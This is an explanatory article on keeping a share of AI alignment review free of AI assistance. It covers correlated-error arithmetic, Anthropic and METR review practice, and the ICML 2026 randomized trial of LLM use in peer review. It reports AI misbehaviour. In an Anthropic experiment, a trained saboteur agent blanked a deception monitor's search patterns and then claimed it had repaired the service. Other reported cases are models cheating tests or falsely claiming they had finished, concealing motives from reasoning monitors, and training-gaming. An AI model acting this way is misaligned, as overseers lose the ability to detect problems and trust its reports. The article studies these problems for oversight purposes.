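# Protocols for keeping part of alignment review free of AI assistance

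## What unassisted alignment review is and why a share of it is kept

Alignment review is the human judgment of whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. Reviewers work at AI companies, at outside evaluators such as the American non-profit METR, and at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They read records of what a system did, check research about it, and assess developers' reports arguing that it is safe enough to use. They now do much of this work with AI tools that sort, summarise and score the records and sometimes draft an opinion. Review is assisted if the reviewer may consult an AI system about the item she is reviewing, and unassisted if she consults none. The unassisted share is the fraction of items that an organisation sets aside for unassisted review.

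Some review is kept unassisted because an AI tool may have the same blind spots as the system under review. A reviewer who uses such a tool may miss the flaws that matter, and nothing in her assisted work will reveal it. Her organisation can compare her assisted verdicts with verdicts reached without the tool, though it is not obvious whether the unassisted ones are better.

### What reviewers look at

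The commonest item is a transcript, the log of an AI agent's session with its instructions, its commands and often its written reasoning. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe one from an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An agent had orders to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing. The service searched the outputs of other models for signs of deception and self-preservation. The agent rewrote the functions that loaded the search patterns so that they returned empty lists, and then reported that it had fixed the service. A reviewer has to notice that the monitor now detects nothing, and then decide whether she is looking at sabotage or at a lazy repair. (It was sabotage: the experimenters had trained the model to do it.)

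Checking a research result is slower. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, gives a small example of what can go wrong. An AI research agent builds a test of whether another model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the name leaks to the model being tested, it may give away the test, and a clean result is then weak evidence that the model doesn't scheme. The code still runs, and the statistics may be fine. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human checker may not think to look for it.

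Reviewers also assess safety reports, in which a developer argues that the risk from a model is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each major claim in one such report on its evidence, its reasoning, and whether METR agrees. One of its more serious objections is to Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4 could not hide bad motives without reasoning about them in writing, where monitors would see it. METR answered that training might make such concealment intuitive for the model, leaving no sign of it in the written reasoning. No single test result settles a dispute like that, so the reviewer has to weigh the arguments, and a fluent AI assistant could strongly influence her judgment.

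### Four routes from an AI system to a human verdict

A review can be unassisted even when an AI system produced the item under review, as is very often the case. The review is assisted if AI has shaped the reviewer's opinion of the item, which can happen in four ways.

The plainest is consultation: the reviewer pastes a piece of code into a chatbot and asks whether it looks harmless.

A reviewer may also see an AI suggestion she didn't request, such as a score or draft verdict displayed beside the item. AI reviewers can be influenced in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's test results, includes a review of the card's alignment chapter by another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The reviewing model had access to internal discussions, where it found the review from the previous system card, and by default it produced a very similar one.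 Anthropic told it to stay away from earlier reviews. The corresponding remedy for human reviewers is a first judgment, a verdict the reviewer records before she sees any AI suggestion on the item.

AI influence over which transcripts people read is harder to see. During the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, had tools running on the older Claude Opus 4.7 summarise them, and had every summary rated for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. A researcher who switched off every tool and read one of those transcripts herself would still be reading one that the Opus 4.7 tools had selected. To avoid this, an organisation must draw raw transcripts at random, which is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If one transcript in a hundred contains clear sabotage, a reviewer who reads fifty random ones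 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one case.

The last route is habit. A reviewer who has worked with AI assistance for a year may search differently, or less well, without it. The skilling effect is the difference in unassisted performance between people used to AI assistance and people who never had it. The evidence on it comes largely from medicine and aviation. Restricting which tools a reviewer can open during a review cannot undo this effect.

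So "unassisted" can mean anything from closing one route to closing all four. The minimal definition, which only rules out consulting an AI about the item, closes one. Suppose two laboratories each report an unassisted share of 10%. In one, reviewers stopped using chatbots for an afternoon and read transcripts that a model had picked. In the other, reviewers who had not used an AI tool for months read raw logs chosen at random. The protection is very different in the two cases, so an outsider can learn little from the percentage unless the laboratory also says which routes it closed.

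### The argument from shared errors

The best available case for keeping a share of review unassisted comes from Bowkis and colleagues, although they do not propose this themselves. They examine how a plan popular among AI developers, to hand more and more alignment research to AI agents, could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The end product of such research is what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Producing one requires tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much can be inferred about behaviour in real use from an honesty test in an artificial setting.

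Two of the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give for expecting undetected errors matter most for review. The first is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, so a model loses reward when a human judge spots an error, and training makes that sort of error rarer. An error the judge misses isn't penalised, and may even earn reward if it makes the result look stronger. After enough rounds, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The second reason is that copies of a model share weights, training data and training process, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the same agent, each with evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rest on one unexamined assumption, they fail together, and anyone who treated them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

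Current models already make errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They grant that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They predict from a plausible mechanism that the remaining errors will become harder to catch, but they don't measure whether this is happening. The prediction also applies less where a benchmark can stand in for judgment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that can be measured this way, and notes that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

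A review tool built on the same model as the research agent, or on a closely related one, shares the agent's weights, data and training process, the factors that Bowkis and colleagues list. It may well accept a bad argument for the same reason that the agent produced it. A reviewer who relies on the tool gets its correct findings but also repeats its misses. Working without the tool removes this source of shared error, which is a reason to keep a share of review unassisted.

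The point about optimisation pressure doesn't support this step and may even count against it. Human approval shaped the training, so the errors that survive are the ones that get past people. An AI tool might catch some that an unassisted reviewer cannot. Bowkis and colleagues are pessimistic about human judgment on these tasks, whoever does the research. They list the biases that human reviewers share as a source of correlated uncertainty, and they recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence that it existed. Removing the AI therefore can't be expected to make a reviewer right, only to change some of the items she gets wrong.

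### What independence buys

That may sound like a small gain, and a little arithmetic shows when it is a large one. Correlated error is the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share p of the flaws put before them, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If the misses were independent, both would miss a given flaw with probability p × p. Correlation adds the covariance of the two misses, which for two yes-or-no events with the same rate p is r·p(1−p). Hence:

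P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p)

With p = 0.2, so that each reviewer alone misses one flaw in five, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Flaws that both miss | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | none |

At r = 1, the second reviewer adds expense but no benefit. Two reviewers who both defer to the same assistant could move toward r = 1 while their individual records still look respectable, because r can't be determined from either reviewer's miss rate alone.

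A less accurate reviewer can be the better second reader if her misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. When the two miss rates differ, say p and q, the added term becomes r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q)). In an invented example, an assisted first reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the second reviewer is also assisted and misses 20%, with r = 0.5, then 12% of flaws get past both. If the second reviewer is instead unassisted and misses 50%, but r is only 0.1, the joint figure is again 12%. At that lower correlation, any unassisted reviewer who misses fewer than half of all flaws is the better partner. This comparison leaves out false alarms, which a weak reviewer may raise in large numbers and which take time to clear.

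Even without AI, r can stay above zero because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are so easy that nobody misses them, and each of two reviewers independently misses 40% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all flaws, and both miss the same 8%, which is what the formula gives at r = 0.25. Two reviewers who had never used an AI tool or met each other would still show this correlation. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training leaves behind the errors people find hardest, the lowest r that unassisted reviewers can reach will rise as models improve.

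An organisation can estimate r for its own reviewers by placing seeded items, which are already known to be flawed or sound, among the real ones. It needs many of them because chance can obscure the effect of correlation in a small sample. With fifty seeded flaws and p = 0.2, two independent reviewers would both miss about two, and two reviewers correlated at 0.5 would both miss about six, a difference small enough for chance to obscure.

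### What developers and evaluators do now

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented case of alignment review, partly because Anthropic meant it as practice for a possible future accountability process (Anthropic, 2025). According to the report, four people at the company wrote the main text, and two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review on behalf of the Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR wrote the external review.

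The external review led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. METR had asked how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to leave bad motives out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that it might not have been. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones; the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR agreed in the end that the risk was low.

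The process protected independence between the human parties in some places but not others. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its questions, so that it could compare the two accounts. It had done one such interview by publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. But Anthropic had sent METR a draft of the internal team's review soon after the report itself, so the two reviews were not formed in isolation. METR's appendix on process covers who received which draft, what METR asked for, and Anthropic's right to check the text for confidential material before publication. It does not mention whether METR's reviewers used AI tools.

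The same gap appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the later model Claude Opus 4.6, even though METR gives advice on this subject there. METR recommends that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with humans verifying the AI judgments, to lower the risk that AI systems collude or that a single system misses something. The review also describes a case where a human share arose by accident. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments that reward power-seeking, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them, and staff then did a basic check of those by hand. Because a software failure determined which environments people checked, and environments that break a scan are unlikely to resemble the other 96%, the check gives little evidence of what the scan missed in the rest.

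METR also uses AI in its own evaluations. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 with helping to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and with detecting many cases of cheating. When METR writes about independence, it usually means independence from the companies. The developers that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve publication, which METR rightly counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a reviewer with this kind of independence can still rely on the developer's model.

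At Anthropic, the volume of material makes some reliance on AI hard to avoid. By Anthropic's account, the alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 involved expert inspection by hand of "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts, tens or hundreds of thousands of generated test transcripts, and automatic screening of a significant fraction of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. All of this drew on more than a hundred hours of expert time. A hundred hours spent only on a thousand transcripts would allow six minutes for each. For the broad behavioural audit, two Claude models probed the target model over about 2,600 sessions, and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic notes that the two investigating models generally agreed. Since they belong to the same model family, their errors could be highly correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would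 be.

At the end of the assessment, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model judged the chapter broadly accurate and candid and found no false statements. It also pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which means choosing behaviour according to how training will grade it. Anthropic agreed that it would be good to have better measurements. The company calls the exercise an "experimental source of additional assurance". Staff had drafted their conclusions before the model commented, so a human version remained on record, although AI tools had supplied much of the evidence behind it.

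None of these accounts of method includes the fraction of the review that was unassisted. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 separate inspection by hand from automatic screening, but inspection by hand can still involve AI assistance. The expert may be reading a transcript that a model selected, with the model's summary open beside it.

### The comparison that is missing

Measuring how AI assistance affects alignment review requires randomly assigning items to an assisted or an unassisted arm and counting the flaws reviewers catch in each. The difference between the arms, with items grouped by the arm they were assigned to, is the effect of assignment. It reflects compliance, the degree to which reviewers work under their assigned condition, because a reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot in the unassisted arm makes the arms more alike. The effect among compliers is the effect of AI use on only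 those reviewers whose use follows their assignment.

The experiment by Treutlein and colleagues comes close to such a trial but lacks one arm. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, added two benign models, and ran an automated auditing agent on all five. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report for each model. One researcher, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

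The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the signal when it averaged over thousands of them, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The experiment therefore compares AI alone with AI plus a human, and the combination did better, though the sample was one auditor and five models. No human worked without the scores. Anyone who did would have had two hours for 2,100 transcripts, or less than four seconds each. Nobody could run a whole audit that way, so a fair test of unassisted review would probably give people a manageable number of items and compare verdicts item by item.

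Bowkis and colleagues list experiments of roughly this type as future work. These would vary how humans and agents divide a research problem and how they review it, then measure which arrangement reaches the correct result. The evidence on protecting an unassisted share comes mostly from other kinds of review, such as peer review, medicine, forensics, examinations and auditing. It transfers imperfectly because alignment reviewers seldom learn the truth about an item, whereas a radiologist's reading can be checked against a later biopsy and an examination has an answer key. If alignment reviewers learn the truth from the behaviour of a deployed model, they learn it too late. As substitutes for such checks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that an expert can judge and a layperson cannot, or finished research whose outcome people know but which is too recent to be in the model's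 training data.

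## Random assignment to assisted and unassisted review: the ICML 2026 experiment

Nobody has yet run a randomized trial of assisted and unassisted review in alignment, but there has been a large one in academic peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports an experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers in 2026. ICML reviewers read whole papers, score them and write a critique, which is close to what an alignment reviewer does when checking a research result. The conference's four program chairs, who had the final say on papers, are among the co-authors.

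Some reviewers were banned from using AI, and others could use it within limits. Average scores were almost the same in both groups. AI assistance may make little difference to a reviewer's verdict, but there are at least two other explanations, and choosing between them requires details about the rules, the reviewers and the amount of cheating.

### The two policies

ICML told each reviewer to follow one of two policies on all her papers. The conservative policy banned large language models (LLMs) at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through web search and spelling or grammar checkers. Under the permissive policy, a reviewer could give the paper to an LLM and use it to explain concepts, search for related work, and polish her text. She could not ask it to summarise the paper, name strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.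 In ICML's example of good practice, the reviewer forms her judgment without the LLM and returns to it only for polishing.

The program chairs and their integrity team explain these choices in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). They had surveyed past reviewers and found them split. The survey closest to the final rules had only 74 respondents, of whom about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% the permissive policy. The chairs forbade summarising, the next most popular use after the three they allowed, because they wanted people to assess the papers. They allowed polishing reluctantly, since it meant they could no longer rely on some AI-text detectors.

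Even the permissive policy was meant to keep the AI's assessment away from the reviewer, so the trial compared a ban with light assistance. An alignment reviewer who reads a transcript alongside a model's score and summary gets much more help than ICML allowed.

The ban also left other AI influences in place. The conservative group could include reviewers who habitually used LLMs. Unassisted reviewers could read their assisted colleagues' reviews during discussion of a paper. The area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, had no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 area chairs who answered a survey by Kim and colleagues, 75 had used an LLM for their duties, most often to polish their writing or to pull together the reviewers' views.

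### Who took part in the randomisation

Kim and colleagues randomised only where nobody had objected. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers. Among reviewers, 2,726 said they preferred the conservative policy, 5,711 preferred the permissive one, and 8,387 accepted either. The researchers ran two randomisations within these limits.

One random assignment was by paper. The researchers randomly picked 10% (1,686) of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy and moved them to the conservative policy. These papers had only conservative reviewers. The other 15,191 could have reviewers of both kinds, which weakens the contrast between the two groups. Kim and colleagues put the number of reviews under the permissive policy at roughly 34,000, all of them on the 15,191 papers, so permissive reviewers wrote only about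 60% of those papers' reviews.

The other randomisation was by reviewer, and included only those who had accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. The researchers assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy, together about a ninth of all main-track reviewers. For the 940 papers with at least one review from each group, they compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, so differences in difficulty between papers can't distort the results.

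The second randomisation excluded reviewers with a firm preference either way, who probably include both the people who refuse to use an LLM and those who rely on it most. The remaining reviewers said they didn't mind, so their results will reveal little about how AI affects a heavy user's judgment.

### What the assignment changed

| Outcome | Papers moved to the conservative policy | Papers left under the permissive policy | Permissive minus conservative reviewers, same paper (95% interval) |
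|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Quality rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The score result is quite precise. An average shift of more than about 0.07 points in either direction, on a six-point scale, is hard to reconcile with the data. The acceptance result is less precise, with a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either way. That margin is implied by Kim and colleagues' counts, since they report a test of the difference (p = 0.56) but no interval. ICML had announced that the program chairs would compensate if the two policies led to systematically different scores. This could have kept acceptance rates similar even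 if AI use had changed the scores, but the scores barely differed, so there was probably nothing to compensate for.

Permissive-policy papers could have both reviewers who were allowed to use an LLM and reviewers who were not, so Kim and colleagues also sorted 12,297 of these papers, each with exactly four reviewers, by how many of the four were allowed to use one. Outcomes were similar for papers with none, some or all permissive reviewers. This check is weaker than the main comparison because the mix of reviewers was not random, but it offers some reassurance that the mixing did not hide a large effect.

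Reviews did get longer under the permissive policy, by about 7% in the comparison of papers and 5.5% in the comparison of reviewers. The results for perceived quality are harder to interpret. Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers 0.08 higher (interval 0.05 to 0.12), while the comparison of reviewers shows no difference. The two results do not conflict, because the interval for the second comparison contains 0.08.

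The area chairs' ratings probably don't measure what an alignment team would care about. The chairs couldn't see which policy a reviewer had followed, which is good, but they gave longer reviews higher ratings. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in ratings between the policies fell from 0.08 to 0.04. They cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues at the 2022 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. The lowest grade on the rating form also includes reviews that appear to be fully LLM-generated, so an area chair who suspects AI use may mark a review down even if its criticisms are right.

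Among reviewers who used an LLM and answered the survey, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. In the randomised comparison, however, reviewers who were allowed to use an LLM were no more confident than those who were told not to. These results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different groups of people. Still, a laboratory that asks its alignment reviewers whether their AI tools help should expect their answers to be more favourable than the results of a trial.

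### From assignment to use

All of these figures measure the effect of being assigned a policy, and many reviewers did not follow theirs. After the conference, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey and received 1,486 responses from reviewers and area chairs. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Of 425 reviewers under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one use the policy explicitly forbade. These forbidden uses included asking for ideas for feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%), and identifying strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% figure covers reviewers who used an LLM to check the paper's technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor forbade. Many reviewers blamed their workload or said they had been unsure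 what was allowed.

A short derivation connects the effect of assignment to the effect of use. Let a1 be the share of reviewers in the assisted arm who use AI, and a0 the share in the unassisted arm. Suppose that nobody uses AI only because it is forbidden. Reviewers then fall into three groups:

- a share a0 would use AI whatever their assignment,
- a share 1 − a1 would never use it,
- and the rest, a share a1 − a0, do as they are told. These are the compliers.

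Reviewers who always use AI, or never do, work the same way in both arms, so they add nothing to the difference between the arms. All of the difference comes from the compliers:

effect of assignment = (a1 − a0) × effect among compliers

If everyone complies, a1 is 1 and a0 is 0, and the two effects are equal. If 70% of reviewers use AI in each arm, the effect of assignment is zero even if using AI has a large effect.

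Dividing by a1 − a0 recovers the effect among compliers, but only under strong assumptions beyond random assignment and the absence of contrary reviewers. The assignment must change the reviews only by changing AI use. At ICML the organisers enforced the ban with hidden instructions in the papers, and a reviewer who feared being caught might have worked more carefully. One reviewer's assignment must also not affect another's review, which is doubtful where reviewers discuss a paper together. The most questionable assumption is that all AI use can be treated as the same, since the formula counts as users both a reviewer under the permissive policy who had an LLM fix her grammar and one under the conservative policy who secretly had it write everything.

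Taken at face value, the survey gives a1 − a0 = 0.915 − 0.225 = 0.69, so the effect among compliers would be about one and a half times the effect of assignment. But the survey is a poor guide to the randomised reviewers because it covered all reviewers, including those who had asked for the ban and presumably kept to it. Respondents were also volunteers, and 41% of them held ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers, though reweighting for this hardly changed the rates. The organisers had also barred known violators from answering.

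Kim and colleagues also ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI-generated text. It classed 48.2% of the conservative group's reviews as human-written, against 35.4% of the permissive group's, and flagged the other 51.8% of the conservative group's reviews as wholly or partly AI-generated. If only 22.5% of the conservative group's reviews came from people who had used an LLM, and Pangram flagged all of them, it would also have had to flag 38% of the remaining reviews to reach 51.8%. Grammar checkers, which the policy tolerated, might account for some false flags, but an error rate of 38% is hard to believe, so secret use among the randomised reviewers was probably well above 22.5%.

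The effect among compliers depends heavily on which figures one believes:

| Basis for a1 − a0 | Value | Effect on score | Effect on length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers for both arms | 0.69 | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.10) | 288 (64 to 513) |
| Survey answer for the permissive arm, Pangram flags for the conservative arm | 0.40 | 0.01 (−0.17 to 0.18) | 501 (111 to 892) |
| Pangram flags for both arms | 0.13 | 0.02 (−0.52 to 0.55) | 1,555 (344 to 2,766) |

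These intervals come from dividing the ones that Kim and colleagues report for the comparison by reviewer. They are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the compliance rates. If a reviewer used an LLM only to understand the paper and then wrote the review alone, Pangram would probably classify the review as human-written. The last row therefore describes the effect of having AI write or rewrite text, assuming that other uses have no effect.

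### Why the scores did not move

Noncompliance can explain part of the null result. Half or more of the conservative group may have used an LLM, so the trial compared some AI use with rather more AI use. Kim and colleagues reply that the small effects can't come simply from reviewers ignoring the rules, because the gap in human-written reviews shows that the assignment did change behaviour. That seems right, but the size of the effect that noncompliance could have hidden depends on how much AI use differed between the groups. If the gap in use was 40 percentage points or more, noncompliance could have hidden an effect of up to about 0.2 of a point on the review score. If the gap was closer to 13 percentage points, it could have hidden half a point, which would matter a great deal to a paper near the borderline.

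A more persuasive explanation is that the permitted help was slight. ICML had forbidden the uses that seem most likely to change a score. Some reviewers broke the rule, but the two arms can't have differed much in how often they used LLMs in these ways. In the survey, 36.5% of permissive reviewers had the LLM do something that the policy reserved for people. Among conservative reviewers the share was at most 22.5%, the proportion who admitted using an LLM at all. The gap is therefore between 14 and 36.5 percentage points. If only these forbidden uses can affect a score, the upper end of the trial's interval corresponds to an effect of 0.19 of a point if the gap was 36.5 points, and 0.51 if it was 14. The trial can't rule out that asking an LLM for its opinion of a paper shifts a reviewer's score by that much.

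In the ICML trial, letting reviewers use an LLM for reading and polishing seems not to have raised or lowered scores on average. This supports the view that AI assistance has little influence on verdicts, at least for the uses ICML allowed. But many verdicts could have changed without moving the average. For example, an LLM might make a reviewer kinder to fluent papers and harsher to clumsily written ones, and the two shifts could cancel out.

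An average also would not reveal correlated error, the main reason for keeping an unassisted share, because two reviewers who use the same assistant can start to agree more without changing the mean score. The published figures allow a rough check. When reviewers of the same paper agree more, averaging evens out their scores less, so the averages should vary more from paper to paper. The standard deviation of the averages was 0.72 under the permissive policy and 0.74 for the papers moved to the conservative one. This small difference is in the opposite direction and could easily be chance, so it gives no sign that LLMs made reviewers more alike. The check is weak, since conservative reviewers wrote about four in ten of the reviews on the permissive papers, and reviewers can agree on a score for different reasons or because they are both right.

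### Three arms at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is running a 2026 experiment that tries to avoid the problems caused by ICML's design. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer to one of three conditions, separately for each paper. Reviewers either work without an LLM, talk freely with an LLM built into the reviewing website with minimal guidance, or use the same kind of tool with more structured guidance. NeurIPS logs everything reviewers type and everything the LLM answers, with names replaced by random strings. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition.

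Assigning by paper means that one reviewer works in several conditions. A harsh reviewer is harsh in all of them, so her harshness cancels when the researchers compare her assisted reviews with her unassisted ones. ICML's comparison by reviewer held the paper constant but let the reviewer vary. Having two assisted arms also lets researchers test whether the way the help is organised matters. An alignment team could compare a chatbot that answers questions with a tool that gives a verdict unprompted in the same way.

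The logs should be much better than asking people months later what they did. Researchers can see whether a reviewer in an assisted arm used the tool at all, which gives a1 directly. They can also distinguish a reviewer who asked what a symbol meant from one who asked whether the paper was good, which addresses the objection that AI use covers different activities.

They can't detect a private chatbot in another browser window. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook forbids all other LLMs, but ICML's ban was just as clear and many reviewers broke it. So a0 is still unknown, as is any private use alongside the official tool. Also, when conditions switch from paper to paper, a reviewer who learns a way of spotting errors from the LLM on one paper may apply it unaided to the next, which makes the arms look more alike than they are. Designs that track reviewers through repeated periods with and without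 AI can partly address this.

Participation is also selective. The handbook describes a plan, with details subject to change, in which every reviewer would have some papers with LLM support and some without. According to the experiment's own page, participants are reviewers who consent, and their papers come from authors who consent. Research on volunteers should require consent, but the people most opposed to AI will tend to stay out, as they did at ICML. An employer can put all its alignment reviewers into such a trial, but the reluctant ones may then not follow their assignments.

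NeurIPS appears to have published no results yet. The results will be based on the area chairs' assessments, as ICML's quality measure was.

### Why the right answer has to be known

Neither conference can determine which group of reviewers was more often right, because there is no agreed true score for a paper and a paper's acceptance depends on the reviews under study. Random assignment gives the two arms papers of similar quality on average, so a difference between their verdicts must come from the assignment or from chance, but it doesn't show which verdicts are better.

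In a hypothetical trial of alignment review, each arm gets 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain real sabotage, though nobody running the trial knows that. The unassisted reviewers flag 170 transcripts, catching 80 of the sabotaged ones and raising 90 false alarms. The assisted reviewers flag 140. They may have caught the same number of sabotaged transcripts with only 60 false alarms, in which case the AI helped, or caught only 50 with 90 false alarms, in which case it did serious harm. An organisation that saw only the totals couldn't tell which had happened, and might well choose assisted review because fewer flags mean less work.

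A panel of experts could judge the reviews instead, but the result then depends on what the panel likes. King and Worthington claim that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct (*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, 2026). According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they paired 134 human reviews with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compare them. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, judging ten pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

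These results are striking, but they only show preferences. An AI judge might prefer another AI's review because the two share tastes or blind spots. Human editors are a better check on this, though an editor who reads a fluent, well-organised critique doesn't necessarily know whether it missed a fatal error. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

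Seeded items avoid the problem because the experimenters already know the answers. The miss rate is the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Both are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

The inserted flaws must be neither too hard nor too easy to find. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. If half of those reviewers had used an AI tool that made them somewhat worse at finding flaws, the experiment could hardly have shown it, because the detection rate was already almost zero. Flaws that every reviewer finds are equally useless. A pilot with a few reviewers can screen out both kinds with little effort.

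A harder limit is that people can only plant flaws they understand, so planted flaws can't represent the unrecognised errors that most worry Bowkis and colleagues. An AI system might do better on planted flaws and worse on unrecognised ones, or the reverse. The nearest substitute is probably finished research whose mistakes were discovered only later, provided that neither the reviewers nor the AI tool has already read about those mistakes.

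### How many seeded items a trial needs

Suppose that assisted reviewers really miss 30% of seeded flaws and unassisted reviewers miss 20%. A trial has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference. If p1 and p2 are the two miss rates, the usual approximation for the number of seeded flaws in each arm is:

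n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 30% and 20%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37 and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives about 291 flaws in each arm.

Now let 22.5% of the unassisted reviews secretly involve AI, as the ICML survey might suggest. If those reviews have the miss rate of assisted ones, the unassisted arm misses 0.775 × 20% + 0.225 × 30% = 22.25%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 7.75, in line with the formula for noncompliance. Because the difference enters as a square, the required number rises to about 501. Noncompliance in the assisted arm makes it worse again:

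| Use of AI in the two arms | Miss rates, assisted and unassisted | Seeded flaws needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the assignment | 30% and 20% | 291 |
| 22.5% secret use in the unassisted arm | 30% and 22.25% | 501 |
| The same, and 8.5% of the assisted arm use no AI | 29.15% and 22.25% | 626 |
| 51.8% secret use, and 8.5% of the assisted arm use no AI | 29.15% and 25.18% | 1,967 |

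The last row uses the share of conservative reviews that Pangram flagged. That share may overstate noncompliance, but the row shows how quickly an unenforced ban can make a trial unaffordable. Spending money on getting reviewers to comply may improve the result more than spending it on extra items. A third arm, as at NeurIPS, also raises the cost. If the researchers compare every pair of arms and divide the 5% significance threshold by three to allow for the extra chances of a false positive, each of the three arms needs 388 items, compared with 291 in each arm of a two-arm trial.

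These numbers treat every reading of a flaw as independent, which fails if each reviewer reads several. Good reviewers catch most of theirs and poor ones miss most, so ten readings by one person carry less information than ten readings by ten people. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one reviewer's results are compared with results from different reviewers. If each reviewer reads m seeded flaws, the required number must be multiplied by

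1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each reviewer checks ten flaws, and results for the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the required sample grows by a factor of 1.9. Each arm then needs 553 flaws instead of 291, which takes 56 reviewers. With 22.5% secret AI use, each arm needs 952 flaws instead of 501, which takes 96 reviewers. An alignment team can't find that many people, though ICML could.

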